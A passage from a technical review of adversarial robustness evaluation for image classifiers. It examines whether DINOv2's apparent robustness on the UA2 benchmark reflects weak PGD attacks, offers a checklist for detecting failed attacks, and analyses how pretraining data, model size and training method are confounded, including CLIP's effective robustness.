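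Most of the failure seems to come from PGD's search rather than its loss, since APGD-CE used the same loss and removed nearly all of the remaining accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues used PGD steps of about 1/255 at all three sizes, so one step covered half the permitted distance at the smallest size. APGD-CE also took twice as many steps, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference came from step size and how much from the longer search.

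On the 100-class version of ImageNet, improving the attack's steps wasn't enough to bring DINOv2's accuracy to zero. APGD-CE still left it at 14.5% to 20.0%, and only APGD-T reduced it to zero. The weaker attack, PGD, also reversed the ranking of the models. At 8/255, PGD left DINOv2 with 37.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 with 15.7%, while the stronger attacks left DINOv2 with 0.0% and the ResNet-50 with 13.6%.

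### What this means for DINOv2's UA2

Kaufmann and colleagues report no equally strong version of the eight UA2 attacks. All eight run PGD through the same network on which PGD failed in the L∞ test. The paper therefore does not test whether failed attacks inflate DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7.

The JPEG score is the most doubtful of the eight. The other undefended models in the main results score 0.0% or 0.2% under this attack, while DINOv2 scores 14.3%, close to its false 15.3% under L∞ PGD. If the true JPEG score is zero and the other seven are right, UA2 falls to 25.9. DINOv2 would still be about 8 points above its predicted UA2.

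An error of this size on every attack would eliminate the surplus. Subtracting 15.3 points from each score, and setting JPEG and Snow to zero because they are already below 15.3, gives a UA2 of 12.7, compared with the 18.0 predicted from clean accuracy. There is no evidence that the error is that large on attacks such as Elastic or Wood, and stronger attacks might also lower the baseline models' scores and thus the prediction. But PGD reduced the large ConvNeXts in the main results to 0.0% at L∞, so the problem may well be worse for DINOv2 than for the models it is compared with.

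APGD can search under the L∞ and L2 limits that the UA2 attacks place on their latent variables. A tester could run it with both losses on DINOv2 and all the baseline models, then refit the line. If DINOv2 stayed nearly ten points above the new line, weak search would no longer be a good explanation for the surplus.

Another test, which takes less computation and can be run first, is to divide all of DINOv2's class scores by a constant, such as 10, before computing the loss, and then repeat the original attacks. The division does not change the predicted class for any image, so a substantial drop in accuracy means that the first attack had a scaling problem. No drop would prove little, because the step size or the loss could still be weakening the attack.

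### Later attacks on DINOv2

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 confirm that DINOv2 has little resistance to small pixel changes. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on top of the small DINOv2 network for PascalVOC, a collection of everyday photos. Plain 50-step PGD at 3/255 reduced its accuracy from 94.9% to 0.0%. Their steps were about a quarter the size of those Kaufmann and colleagues used, which may be why PGD worked here, although the network and dataset also differed.

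Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), got the same 0.0% on PascalVOC for both the small and the base network. They also tried an attack that ignores the classifier and makes DINOv2's features as different as possible from the originals. An overconfident classifier can't block this attack, because it doesn't use the class probabilities. When they aimed it at the features of the image patches, accuracy fell to 0.1% for the small network and 0.0% for the base network. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) also describes a feature attack that completely breaks DINOv2, and conjectures that such attacks exploit the extremely large internal values that appear in big networks.

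Pulfer and colleagues tested four sizes of DINOv2 on image retrieval, in this case finding other photos of the same building, and larger networks barely helped. The score is mean average precision, with a maximum of 100.

| DINOv2 network | Parameters | Clean | Under feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 82.1 | 0.6 |
| Base | 85 million | 85.7 | 1.6 |
| Large | 303 million | 87.9 | 1.0 |
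| Giant | 1,136 million | 85.2 | 7.4 |

The giant network did a little better but still lost more than 90% of its clean score. Its score of 7.4 is also an upper bound, because the search ran for only 50 steps. In the dithering paper, Belousov and colleagues used three attacks at 3/255 on each of the small, base and large networks, and all nine retrieval scores were below 1.6.

The effect of network size varies when a defence is in place. When an attacker ignored the dithering, retrieval scores under the strongest attack were 72.0 for the small network, 82.8 for the base and 88.9 for the large. In Khan and Krawczyk's anomaly detector, the small network was the most robust. It scored 76.2 under 20-step PGD, compared with 68.0 for the base and 69.8 for the large, on a scale where 50 is chance. Neither result shows that a larger network is more robust by itself or tests the effect of more pretraining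 images.

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about DINOv2 from tests on detectors of AI-generated images. Against the detector built on DINOv2, neither white-box PGD nor the paper's own attack had a success rate above 0.62, and the paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's self-supervised features. That may be right, but a PGD result can't establish it, because PGD also stalled on DINOv2 in the ImageNet tests and the apparent robustness then vanished. A two-class detector also needs a modified DLR loss, because the standard formula uses at least the third-highest score. *Busting the Paper Ballot* used such a modification to overcome the zero gradients in its two-class networks.

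### Random and optimised distortions

A failed search can leave little more than a random distortion, so a test meant to measure the worst case can end up measuring something closer to the average case. These are very different tests. Kaufmann and colleagues scored six ResNet-50s on the eight attacks, first with random latent variables and then with optimised ones:

| Training | Random | Optimised (UA2) |
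|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| L2 adversarial training | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| L∞ adversarial training (8/255) | 40.6 | 10.0 |

(AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup are ways of altering or blending the training images.)

The ordinary network scores 12.0 points higher than the L2-trained one on random distortions but 12.3 points lower on optimised ones. Much of its lead on random distortions probably comes from its clean accuracy, which is 20 points higher. DeepAugment scores highest on random distortions, 5.0 points above ordinary training, but its lead over ordinary training is only 1.4 points when the attacker optimises the distortions.

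The small DINOv2 network shows the same split on PascalVOC. Belousov and colleagues measured 94.5% accuracy on blurred images, 94.6% after JPEG compression and 94.4% in greyscale, all within about half a point of its clean accuracy. Under PGD, its accuracy fell to 0.0%. If larger-scale pretraining improves results on random distortions, that is a real finding, but it doesn't show that the model will resist an attacker, however many models a study covers.

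The random version also works as a control. If optimisation barely lowers a model's score, either the model is unusually robust or the optimisation failed. The published tables give random scores for several smaller networks but not for DINOv2.

### A checklist

The following checks detect most failed attacks. The tester should also run them on the baseline models. Otherwise, the large model is tested more strictly than the models used to predict its score.

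1. **Increase ε until accuracy reaches zero.** With no limit, the attacker could turn the picture into one of another class, so an L∞ or L2 attack that never reaches zero is faulty, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Accuracy should never rise along the way, and an early plateau like DINOv2's needs an explanation.

2. **Add steps until accuracy stops falling.** *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) used 2,000 PGD steps on its defended networks and found no significant further drop. The tester should try several step sizes too, since a longer search with a bad step size may not help.

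3. **Restart from several random points.** An image should count as correct only if it survives every restart. This is different from measuring how much the average score varies between random seeds. For both the ordinary and the L2-trained ResNet-50, that standard deviation was 0.1 points or less, so the random start can't explain a gap of several points between those two. But low variation doesn't rule out gradient masking, because an attack can fail in the same way every time.

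4. **Use more than one loss.** At a minimum, this means cross-entropy and targeted DLR. For L∞ and L2 attacks, AutoAttack already includes both.

5. **Try adversarial images made on other models.** If these fool the model more often than a direct white-box attack does, the white-box attack is broken. Kaufmann and colleagues ran this check on four smaller networks, and the direct attack was stronger on average for each. ViT-small, for instance, kept 6.5% under direct attack and at least 53.3% on images made for other networks. DINOv2 was not among the four.

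6. **Run a search without gradients.** Square Attack does this for pixel changes, and a random search over the latent variables can do it for the UA2 attacks. If it beats the gradient-based version, the gradients are misleading. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) includes this among its basic checks, and also confirms that attacks with many steps beat an attack with one.

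7. **Keep every success and publish the settings.** The code should save any image that fools the model, even if a later step undoes the error. Small differences in set-up can matter a great deal. Kaufmann and colleagues give the ordinary ResNet-50 a UA2 of 1.6 in their main results and 13.2 in the direct attacks of their transfer test, with no explanation for the gap.

The fifth check can catch a broken attack, but passing it is weak evidence of robustness. Pulfer and colleagues found that adversarial images made on one pretrained network only sometimes fooled another. In a ten-class test, a version of DINOv2 that they had fully fine-tuned on ImageNet correctly labelled 92.0% of the images made to fool the original DINOv2 and its classifier, but an attacker with access to the fine-tuned network could attack it directly.

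## Separating pretraining data from model size and training method

Even if DINOv2's surplus robustness holds up under stronger attacks, its 142 million pretraining images may not be the cause. The large DINOv2 network was trained on about 120 times as many images as an ordinary ResNet-50, but it also has 12 times as many parameters (306 million versus 25.6 million, according to Zimmerli and colleagues) and a different architecture and training method.

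Models also differ in two ways that are easy to overlook. The first is image resolution, since some models process images 224 pixels wide and others 384. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, adapting a ResNet-50 to another resolution lowered its accuracy under PGD by five points. The second is augmentation, the random alteration of training images, which some recipes use much more heavily than others.

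The fitted curve accounts only for clean accuracy, so any remaining difference in robustness could come from any other difference between the models, such as pretraining data, model size or training method. The best evidence comes from pairs of models that differ only in their pretraining data. Such pairs are scarce, partly because developers usually save their largest datasets for their largest networks, and most published pairs also differ slightly in other ways.

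### A billion photos and one ResNeXt

The closest match in the 2019 suite is a ResNeXt-101 with and without pretraining on about a billion Instagram photos. Kang and colleagues attacked both versions, using 200 steps to push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the UAR of both versions and four other networks for each attack.

| | SqueezeNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 | **ResNeXt-101, about a billion photos** | ResNet-50 with AugMix |
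|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.1% | 91.6% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| Fog | 20.1 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 14.1 | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| Snow | 9.8 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| L1 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 20.1 | 20.7 | 28.3 | 34.3 |
| Elastic | 25.9 | 22.6 | 24.9 | 26.5 | 29.4 | 38.8 |
| Gabor | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| JPEG | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| mUAR | 12.8 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 13.4 | **19.0** | 23.2 |

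The photos raised the mUAR by 5.6 points, and clean accuracy doesn't seem to explain the gain. Across the first four networks, clean accuracy rises by almost 12 points while the mUAR stays between 12.0 and 13.4. A straight line fitted to those four predicts an mUAR of 13.1 for a network with 97.1% clean accuracy, or 13.3 if clean accuracy is first converted to logits. The pretrained ResNeXt's mUAR is nearly six points above either prediction.

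That 5.6-point surplus is uncertain because the line is fitted to four older networks and extrapolated beyond the most accurate of them. On the 2023 suite, scores rise steeply with clean accuracy among the more accurate models. The two ResNeXts have clean accuracies of 79.3% and 82.2% on the full ImageNet test, for which the UA2 line predicts scores of 4.0 and 7.4. If the mUAR also starts to rise at about this level, clean accuracy would explain part of the surplus.

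The gain is also uneven across attacks. Fog, Snow and L1 account for 83% of it, and JPEG for almost none. Fog alone accounts for more than a third, but the ResNeXt trained without the photos was unusually weak against Fog. Even with the photos, the ResNeXt scored only about six points higher on Fog than SqueezeNet, a tiny network with far lower clean accuracy, which scored 20.1.

Orhan's results are also a reason to check whether the attack search ran for enough steps. The ResNeXts pretrained on Instagram photos had some resistance to a 10-step PGD attack, but it declined rapidly as the number of steps grew. Kang and colleagues used 200 steps, which makes this less of a worry, though they did not publish a separate check for these two networks on Fog or Snow.

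AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 by 10.0 points without any extra photos. Although the ResNet-50 is much smaller than the billion-photo ResNeXt, with AugMix it beats the ResNeXt on every attack except JPEG, where both score close to the minimum. If augmentation varied along with the data in a comparison, researchers could easily attribute a gain of this size to the data. The gains from AugMix and from larger-scale pretraining are both small compared with the mUAR of 50.7 that a ResNet-50 reaches with L2 adversarial training.

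### ImageNet-22K and the ConvNeXts

On the 2023 suite, the matching pair is ConvNeXt-V2-large with and without ImageNet-22K. Kaufmann and colleagues list the version without it by its parameter count, 198 million. Their results also allow three comparisons between ConvNeXt V1 and V2 models of equal size, trained on the same number of images but with different training methods.

| Change | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Rise predicted by the line | Actual rise |
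|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 to V2, 28 million parameters | 82.1% → 83.0% | 5.1 → 9.8 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| V1 to V2, 89 million | 83.8% → 84.9% | 9.7 → 14.9 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| V1 to V2, 198 million | 84.3% → 85.8% | 10.6 → 19.1 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| **V2, 198 million, adding ImageNet-22K** | 85.8% → 87.3% | 19.1 → 19.2 | 7.1 | **0.1** |

Adding ImageNet-22K raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and left UA2 unchanged. Even the raw-percentage line, which is less steep than the logit line, predicts a 2.3-point rise in UA2. The pretrained model's shortfall, judged alone, depended on the scale of the fit, but comparing the models with and without ImageNet-22K shows that effective robustness fell on both scales, by about 2 points on the raw scale and 7 on the logit scale. A 2-point fall is within the normal scatter of the baseline models, while a 7-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance.

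Kaufmann and colleagues give results by attack only for the pretrained version, so the average could be unchanged because a large gain on one attack offset a large loss on another.

From V1 to V2, by contrast, UA2 rose by two to three and a half points more than clean accuracy predicts at all three sizes, with no additional images. V2 added both self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer, which rescales values inside the network, so we can't tell which one mattered. But the figures do show that a change of method can produce the kind of surplus people usually attribute to data.

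*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) provides a similar comparison for ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer. Ordinary training on ImageNet-1K gave 75.8% clean accuracy, and pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave 84.6%. But a masked autoencoder, a self-supervised method in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, reached 83.6% using only ImageNet-1K images, so most of the improvement in clean accuracy was possible without the larger dataset. On ImageNet-C, the masked autoencoder achieved about two thirds of the improvement seen with ImageNet-21k pretraining.

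### Why the two pairs disagree

The ResNeXt pair suggests a real gain from pretraining data and the ConvNeXt pair suggests none, but the two pairs differ in too many ways for one result to refute the other.

Fog and L1 account for 59% of the ResNeXt gain, and neither is among the eight attacks used to compute UA2. On the four attacks whose names appear in both suites, the photos raised the average UAR by 3.4 points. The mUAR also includes small distortion sizes, so it can reflect an improvement that would not show up in UA2, which is measured at medium strength.

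The pretraining datasets differ even more. The ResNeXt was pretrained on nearly a thousand times as many Instagram images as there are images in ImageNet-1K, while ImageNet-22K is only about eleven times larger than ImageNet-1K. If robustness grows by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in images, the ResNeXt pair should show roughly three times the effect of ImageNet-22K pretraining. Hashtags also cover a messier range of pictures than ImageNet's categories.

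The models' different starting points may matter most. The ResNeXt had plain supervised training, whereas ConvNeXt V2 had already had self-supervised pretraining, and extra images may add little to a network that has learned most of the useful features another way. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) similarly reports no additional benefit from starting adversarial training with ImageNet-21k weights.

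### Eight networks on three datasets

A single pair can't show whether the effect of data depends on the network. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) compared eight network designs, each pretrained separately on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21k and Google's 300-million-image JFT collection. All the networks were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The attack was eight-step PGD with a limit of 1/255, on 1,000 validation images.

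Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. The number after the slash in a ViT's name is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into, and "x3" in a ResNet's name means its layers are three times the usual width.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21k | JFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 77.8 / 14.3 | 83.4 / 10.3 | 85.6 / 5.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 73.0 / 17.2 | 81.1 / 15.9 | 81.2 / 9.5 |
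| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 75.4 / 13.0 | 85.3 / 16.2 | 86.4 / 19.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 million | 71.5 / 16.0 | 81.9 / 24.7 | 86.7 / 17.6 |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 million | 77.4 / 2.0 | 82.1 / 10.5 | 82.2 / 8.1 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 million | 80.6 / 4.8 | 84.4 / 13.0 | 83.9 / 13.4 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 80.2 / 7.3 | 85.8 / 14.4 | 86.1 / 19.5 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 80.0 / 10.5 | 84.6 / 13.9 | 86.1 / 17.9 |
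| Average | | 77.0 / 10.6 | 83.6 / 14.9 | 84.8 / 13.9 |

Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that pretraining on larger datasets improves robustness to these attacks. This holds for all four ResNets when either large dataset replaces ImageNet-1K, but not for the two base-sized transformers, which became more accurate on clean images and less accurate under attack. Going from ImageNet-21k to JFT, which has more than twenty times as many images, helped four networks and hurt four, and average accuracy under attack fell by a point. With only 1,000 test images, differences of two or three points may be due to chance, but several of the differences are much larger.

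For the two ViTs with 16-pixel patches, the effect of the pretraining data depended strongly on network size. Switching to JFT lowered the smaller ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack from 14.3% to 5.4% but raised the larger ViT-L/16's from 13.0% to 19.7%. Testing only one of them would not have shown this difference.

The table also shows that fitting one baseline line to different architectures can mislead. Among the networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, the transformers average 74.4% clean accuracy and 15.1% under attack, while the ResNets average 79.6% and 6.2%. A line fitted to all eight would slope downwards, so nearly any accurate pretrained model would appear more robust than its clean accuracy predicts.

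An eight-step search is weak by current standards, so these accuracies are loose upper bounds, and accuracy under small pixel changes may not predict accuracy under Snow or Wood. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also used saved networks from other teams instead of training their own, so training length may have varied with the dataset. The mixed pattern does have some support from Liu and colleagues, who found that ImageNet-21k pretraining raised robustness to attacks for ConvNeXt and ViT but lowered it for Swin, another transformer.

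### Thirty-six models and one regression

When there are too few well-matched pairs of models, researchers can collect many mismatched ones and try to separate the influences statistically. Zimmerli and colleagues did this in September 2025, using 36 models and datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested six kinds of distortion, none of them optimised against the models: random colour changes, two families of geometric masks laid over the image, objects cut out and pasted onto artificial backgrounds, ImageNet-C corruptions, and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other renditions.

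They first fitted the average attack success rate (ASR, in percent) to dataset size alone, and then to dataset size and parameter count together:

ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(images)

ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

Ten times more data lowers attack success by 3.2 points in the first formula and by less than half a point in the second, where ten times more parameters lower it by 12.5 points. The largest dataset is about 18,000 times the size of the smallest. Across that range, more data lowers attack success by 13.5 points in the first formula and by 2.0 in the second.

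The difference arises because the models with more data also tend to be bigger. The correlation between the two is 0.59. Standard regression algebra shows how much this matters:

3.16 = 0.46 + 12.53 × 0.215

The last number is the increase in log₁₀(parameters) that accompanies a tenfold increase in data in this sample, equivalent to about 1.6 times as many parameters. On this reading, larger networks account for 2.7 of the 3.2 points that seem to come from data.

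The figure of 0.46 is not a reliable estimate of the true effect of data. Zimmerli and colleagues handled the correlation between the two variables by converting them into uncorrelated components, fitting a line, and converting back. If both components are kept, this gives the same answer as ordinary regression and separates the variables' effects no better. The formula also assumes that data has the same effect on every network. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results on random corruptions contradict this. Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 lowered accuracy by 2.9 points with ImageNet-1K pretraining but raised it by 8.4 with JFT.

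The joint formula omits the source of the images, which also matters. Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted models trained on web-crawled datasets separately from those trained on other datasets. In each group, attack success fell by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in dataset size, compared with 3.2 for all models together. At equal dataset size, though, the web-trained models were about 6.6 points more vulnerable. Web datasets are usually the largest, so pooling the groups makes additional data look less useful than it is within either group. Many of the web-trained models are also zero-shot classifiers, so the groups differ in more than image source.

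Errors in the listed pretraining data would distort the fit further. Zimmerli and colleagues list a large Swin as trained on ImageNet-1K alone, and it is among the most robust models trained on so little data. Liu and colleagues, who took most of their ordinary models from public releases, include the large Swin only in a version pretrained on ImageNet-21k. If the Swin in the regression is actually that version, the regression overstates how robust models trained on the smaller dataset are.

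Neither coefficient measures effective robustness, because the analysis uses clean accuracy only to choose which images count towards attack success. Zimmerli and colleagues say the trends should be tested on gradient-based attacks.

There is reason to doubt that they would. The four DINOv2 networks are all listed as pretrained on the same 142 million images. Under the second family of masks, attack success falls from 39.7% for the smallest network to 8.1% for the largest. Yet all four lost over 90% of their retrieval score when Pulfer and colleagues optimised an attack against the networks' features.

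### Matched models within the thirty-six

The same collection includes models that have similar networks but different data, which avoids the regression altogether. Zimmerli and colleagues single out four CLIP models of the ViT-L/14 size:

| Training data | Image-text pairs | Clean accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 72.3% | 27.1% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 74.2% | 24.3% |
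| DFN-2B, filtered for quality | 2 billion | 78.9% | 24.0% |
| LAION-2B and COYO-700M, in part | 2 billion | 77.4% | 18.5% |

Zimmerli and colleagues list the last of the four architectures as EVA02, a different variant, and the first with a different activation function (the simple formula applied to each value inside the network), although they call all four identical. The 5.8-point gap between EVA02 and the full MetaCLIP model may therefore have little to do with data.

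The two MetaCLIP models are the closest match. Attack success fell by 2.8 points with 6.25 times as many pairs, or 3.5 points per tenfold increase. That is much closer to the 3.2 from the formula that ignores network size than to the 0.46 from the formula that includes it. Clean accuracy also rose by 1.9 points, so some of the improvement may be the usual benefit of being a better classifier.

Filtering changed which distortions a model could handle. The DFN-2B model has 4.7 points more clean accuracy than the full MetaCLIP model but nearly the same average attack success. It did better on colour changes and corruptions and worse on heavy masks. Under the most opaque circles, attackers succeeded on 87.7% of its images, compared with 77.3% for MetaCLIP. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects. If they are right, the difference on masks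 came from the content of the pretraining data, which the number of images doesn't measure.

Another pair consists of two versions of BEiTv2, a self-supervised transformer, one of which had an extra round of training on ImageNet-21k before the final round on ImageNet-1K. With the extra round, clean accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.2%, and average attack success fell from 25.4% to 20.1%. Two of the 24 distortion settings, one mask and one noisy background, account for about half of that fall, and without them the fall is 2.7 points.

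Essentially the same extra dataset reduced BEiTv2's errors on random distortions but did not improve ConvNeXt V2's average performance under optimised attacks. The networks differ, but we would expect this result if more varied training images mainly teach a model to tolerate random distortions.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of architecture but doesn't separate pretraining data from training method. It compares CLIP networks of similar size trained with the same method, and finds that blurring, compressing or recolouring an image changes the output of transformers less than that of ResNets. However, its six models come from only two families, CLIP and DINOv2, so whenever the pretraining data changes, the training method changes too.

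### A comparison that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would change the pretraining images and keep everything else the same. Ramanujan and colleagues offer a good template from their work on wildlife photos. To compare more classes with more images per class, they fixed the total at 60,000 images and raised one while lowering the other. They also trained many networks on each dataset and compared whole trend lines, which is safer than comparing two individual models. For unforeseen attacks, the steps could be these:

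1. Draw nested subsets of about 1.3 million, 13 million, 130 million and 1.3 billion images from one source, so that each contains the smaller ones and the mix of pictures stays the same. Remove copies of the test images.

2. Pretrain at least two sizes of a transformer and two of a convolutional network on every subset. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 moved in opposite directions, so one network is not enough.

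3. Use one training objective, one augmentation recipe and one resolution throughout. Give every network the same number of training steps, then repeat part of the experiment with the best training length for each subset. At equal steps, a network sees each picture in the smallest subset a thousand times as often as one in the largest, which may hurt it for reasons unrelated to variety.

4. Fine-tune every network on ImageNet-1K in the same way, and save several versions along the way. These versions have different clean accuracies, which makes it possible to draw a separate line for each subset and architecture.

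5. Run all eight attacks at three sizes, with random distortions as a control and a stronger search as a check. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used one possible check that needs no gradient, trying all 2,511 combinations of a set of shifts and rotations.

6. Compare the lines at the same clean accuracy, within the range that every subset reaches.

The number of networks needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. The nine baseline models typically fall 1.6 points above or below the UA2 line. With that scatter, detecting a two-point difference between two subsets with 80% probability would take roughly ten independently trained networks per subset. A five-point difference would take two or three per subset. Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run don't count as independent networks.

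If the lines for the smallest and largest subsets coincide, extra images improve robustness only as much as clean accuracy predicts. If the line for the largest subset is higher for every network, the extra images add robustness beyond that prediction. If it is higher only for large networks, the added robustness can't be attributed to data or size alone.

Most research groups can't pretrain on a billion images dozens of times, but a smaller test requires no training. Liu, Dong and colleagues' benchmark includes eight networks both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining: three ConvNeXts, three ViTs and two Swins. Running the eight attacks at three sizes on all sixteen versions would take 384 runs. The ConvNeXt pairs would be the most informative, because clean accuracy differs by only 1.4 to 2.3 points within each pair. The ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K alone reach 74% to 76%, seven to eleven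 points below their pretrained counterparts, so differences within those pairs would reflect the weak training recipe as much as the data.

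## Judging CLIP and other models trained on web data

The predictions so far are all based on clean ImageNet accuracy, which suits models trained on ImageNet. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned web images, and a zero-shot CLIP classifier gets no ImageNet training, so the ImageNet test set already differs from the data it learned from. Its ImageNet accuracy may understate how well it classifies images like those in its training data, and a line fitted to ImageNet-trained models may underestimate its robustness.

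Whether CLIP appears more or less robust than its clean accuracy predicts could depend on whether it is used as a zero-shot classifier or with a linear head. The best CLIP model has 76.2% clean accuracy as a zero-shot classifier, for which the UA2 line predicts a UA2 of 2.2, and 85.4% with a linear head, for which it predicts 15.2. If both versions had a UA2 of 10, the zero-shot version would be about eight points above the line and the linear-head version about five points below it.

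DINOv2 has a milder form of the problem, because its pretraining images were chosen partly for their resemblance to ImageNet's.

### CLIP's lead on natural images

CLIP's developers reported in 2021 that all their zero-shot models had far higher effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on seven sets of unattacked images. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other sets shrank by up to 75%. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, made the same comparison for several network designs. These are their results for ResNet-101:

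| Test images | Trained on ImageNet-1K | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.3% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photos, same procedure) | 64.3% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 37.7% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 41.1% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 32.6% | 44.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photos that fooled a ResNet-50) | 2.7% | 29.4% |

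CLIP is 14 points worse on ImageNet and 30 points better on ImageNet-R. It stays behind only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet.

CLIP loses much of this lead when it is adapted to ImageNet. The linear head that added 9.2 points on ImageNet also raised accuracy on ImageNetV2, but it lowered accuracy on the four sets below ImageNetV2 in the table, by 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) to 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). As a result, CLIP's average over the seven sets fell slightly. CLIP's developers also trained heads on a few labelled images per class. With 16 per class, the head matched the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet but was less robust on the other sets.

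Some of the test images may have been in CLIP's training data. Wang and colleagues removed test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a public photo collection that overlaps with CLIP's training set, and accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell. CLIP's developers had searched their full training set for near-duplicates of images in 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. Removing the duplicates rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The two results are hard to compare exactly because removing every similar image also changes the difficulty of the remaining test. Training on similar pictures could explain much of a 30-point lead on ImageNet-R, though copied test images probably explain little of it.

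### Changing the clean test set reverses the result

Shi and colleagues tested how much CLIP's advantage depends on using ImageNet as the clean test set. They trained ordinary classifiers on ImageNet and CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photos. They also made a second clean test set from held-out YFCC photos, which they labelled automatically by matching captions to ImageNet class names. Then they compared 36 ImageNet models with 13 YFCC models on ImageNetV2.

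Models trained on YFCC mostly did better on ImageNetV2 than models trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy. When the two groups were compared at the same YFCC accuracy instead, the ImageNet models mostly did better on ImageNetV2. In both comparisons, the models that looked more robust were those that had not trained on images like the ones in the clean test set.

The same reversal occurred without language training, in ordinary classifiers trained on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of CIFAR-like images. On average, the ImageNet models scored 3.9 points higher than their CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted, and the CIFAR-10 models scored 1.7 points lower. When the predictions were based on ImageNet accuracy instead, the CIFAR-10 models did better relative to their predicted scores than the ImageNet models did.

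The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose is to predict from both clean accuracies together:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here x is accuracy on one clean test set and y is accuracy on the other. Least squares gives the weights w_x and w_y and the constant b, as it does with a single predictor, but the fit is now a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still actual accuracy minus predicted accuracy.

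An invented example shows how a plane can remove both apparent advantages. Let w_x be 0.6, w_y 0.4 and b −0.4, and suppose that four models lie exactly on the plane:

| Model | ImageNet | Web test set | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained, large | 70% | 40% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet-trained, small | 50% | 22% | 28.8% |
| Web-trained, large | 50% | 60% | 44.1% |
| Web-trained, small | 30% | 40% | 25.5% |

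Of the two models with 50% accuracy on ImageNet, the web-trained one is 15 points more accurate under changed conditions. Of the two with 40% accuracy on the web test set, the ImageNet-trained one is 23 points more accurate under changed conditions. Which model looks more robust therefore depends on which clean accuracy is used for the comparison. When both clean accuracies are used to predict accuracy under changed conditions, the prediction is exactly right for every model.

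### How much of the advantage remains

Shi and colleagues fitted planes to 103 models for the comparison with YFCC and to 107 for a comparison with LAION-15M, a set of 15 million image-text pairs from the web. They included models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and web data, and trained many models on only part of a dataset to get a wide range of accuracies. The surplus in the table is the average, in percentage points, for models trained only on web data.

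| Web data | Test images | R², ImageNet only | R², both clean sets | Surplus, ImageNet only | Surplus, both clean sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | ImageNetV2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| YFCC | ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | +3.4 | +1.1 |
| YFCC | ImageNet Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| YFCC | ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | +3.3 | +1.3 |
| LAION | ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
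| LAION | ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| LAION | ImageNet Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| LAION | ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 | +1.8 |

On average, the surplus fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points for the YFCC models and from 6.0 to zero for the LAION models.

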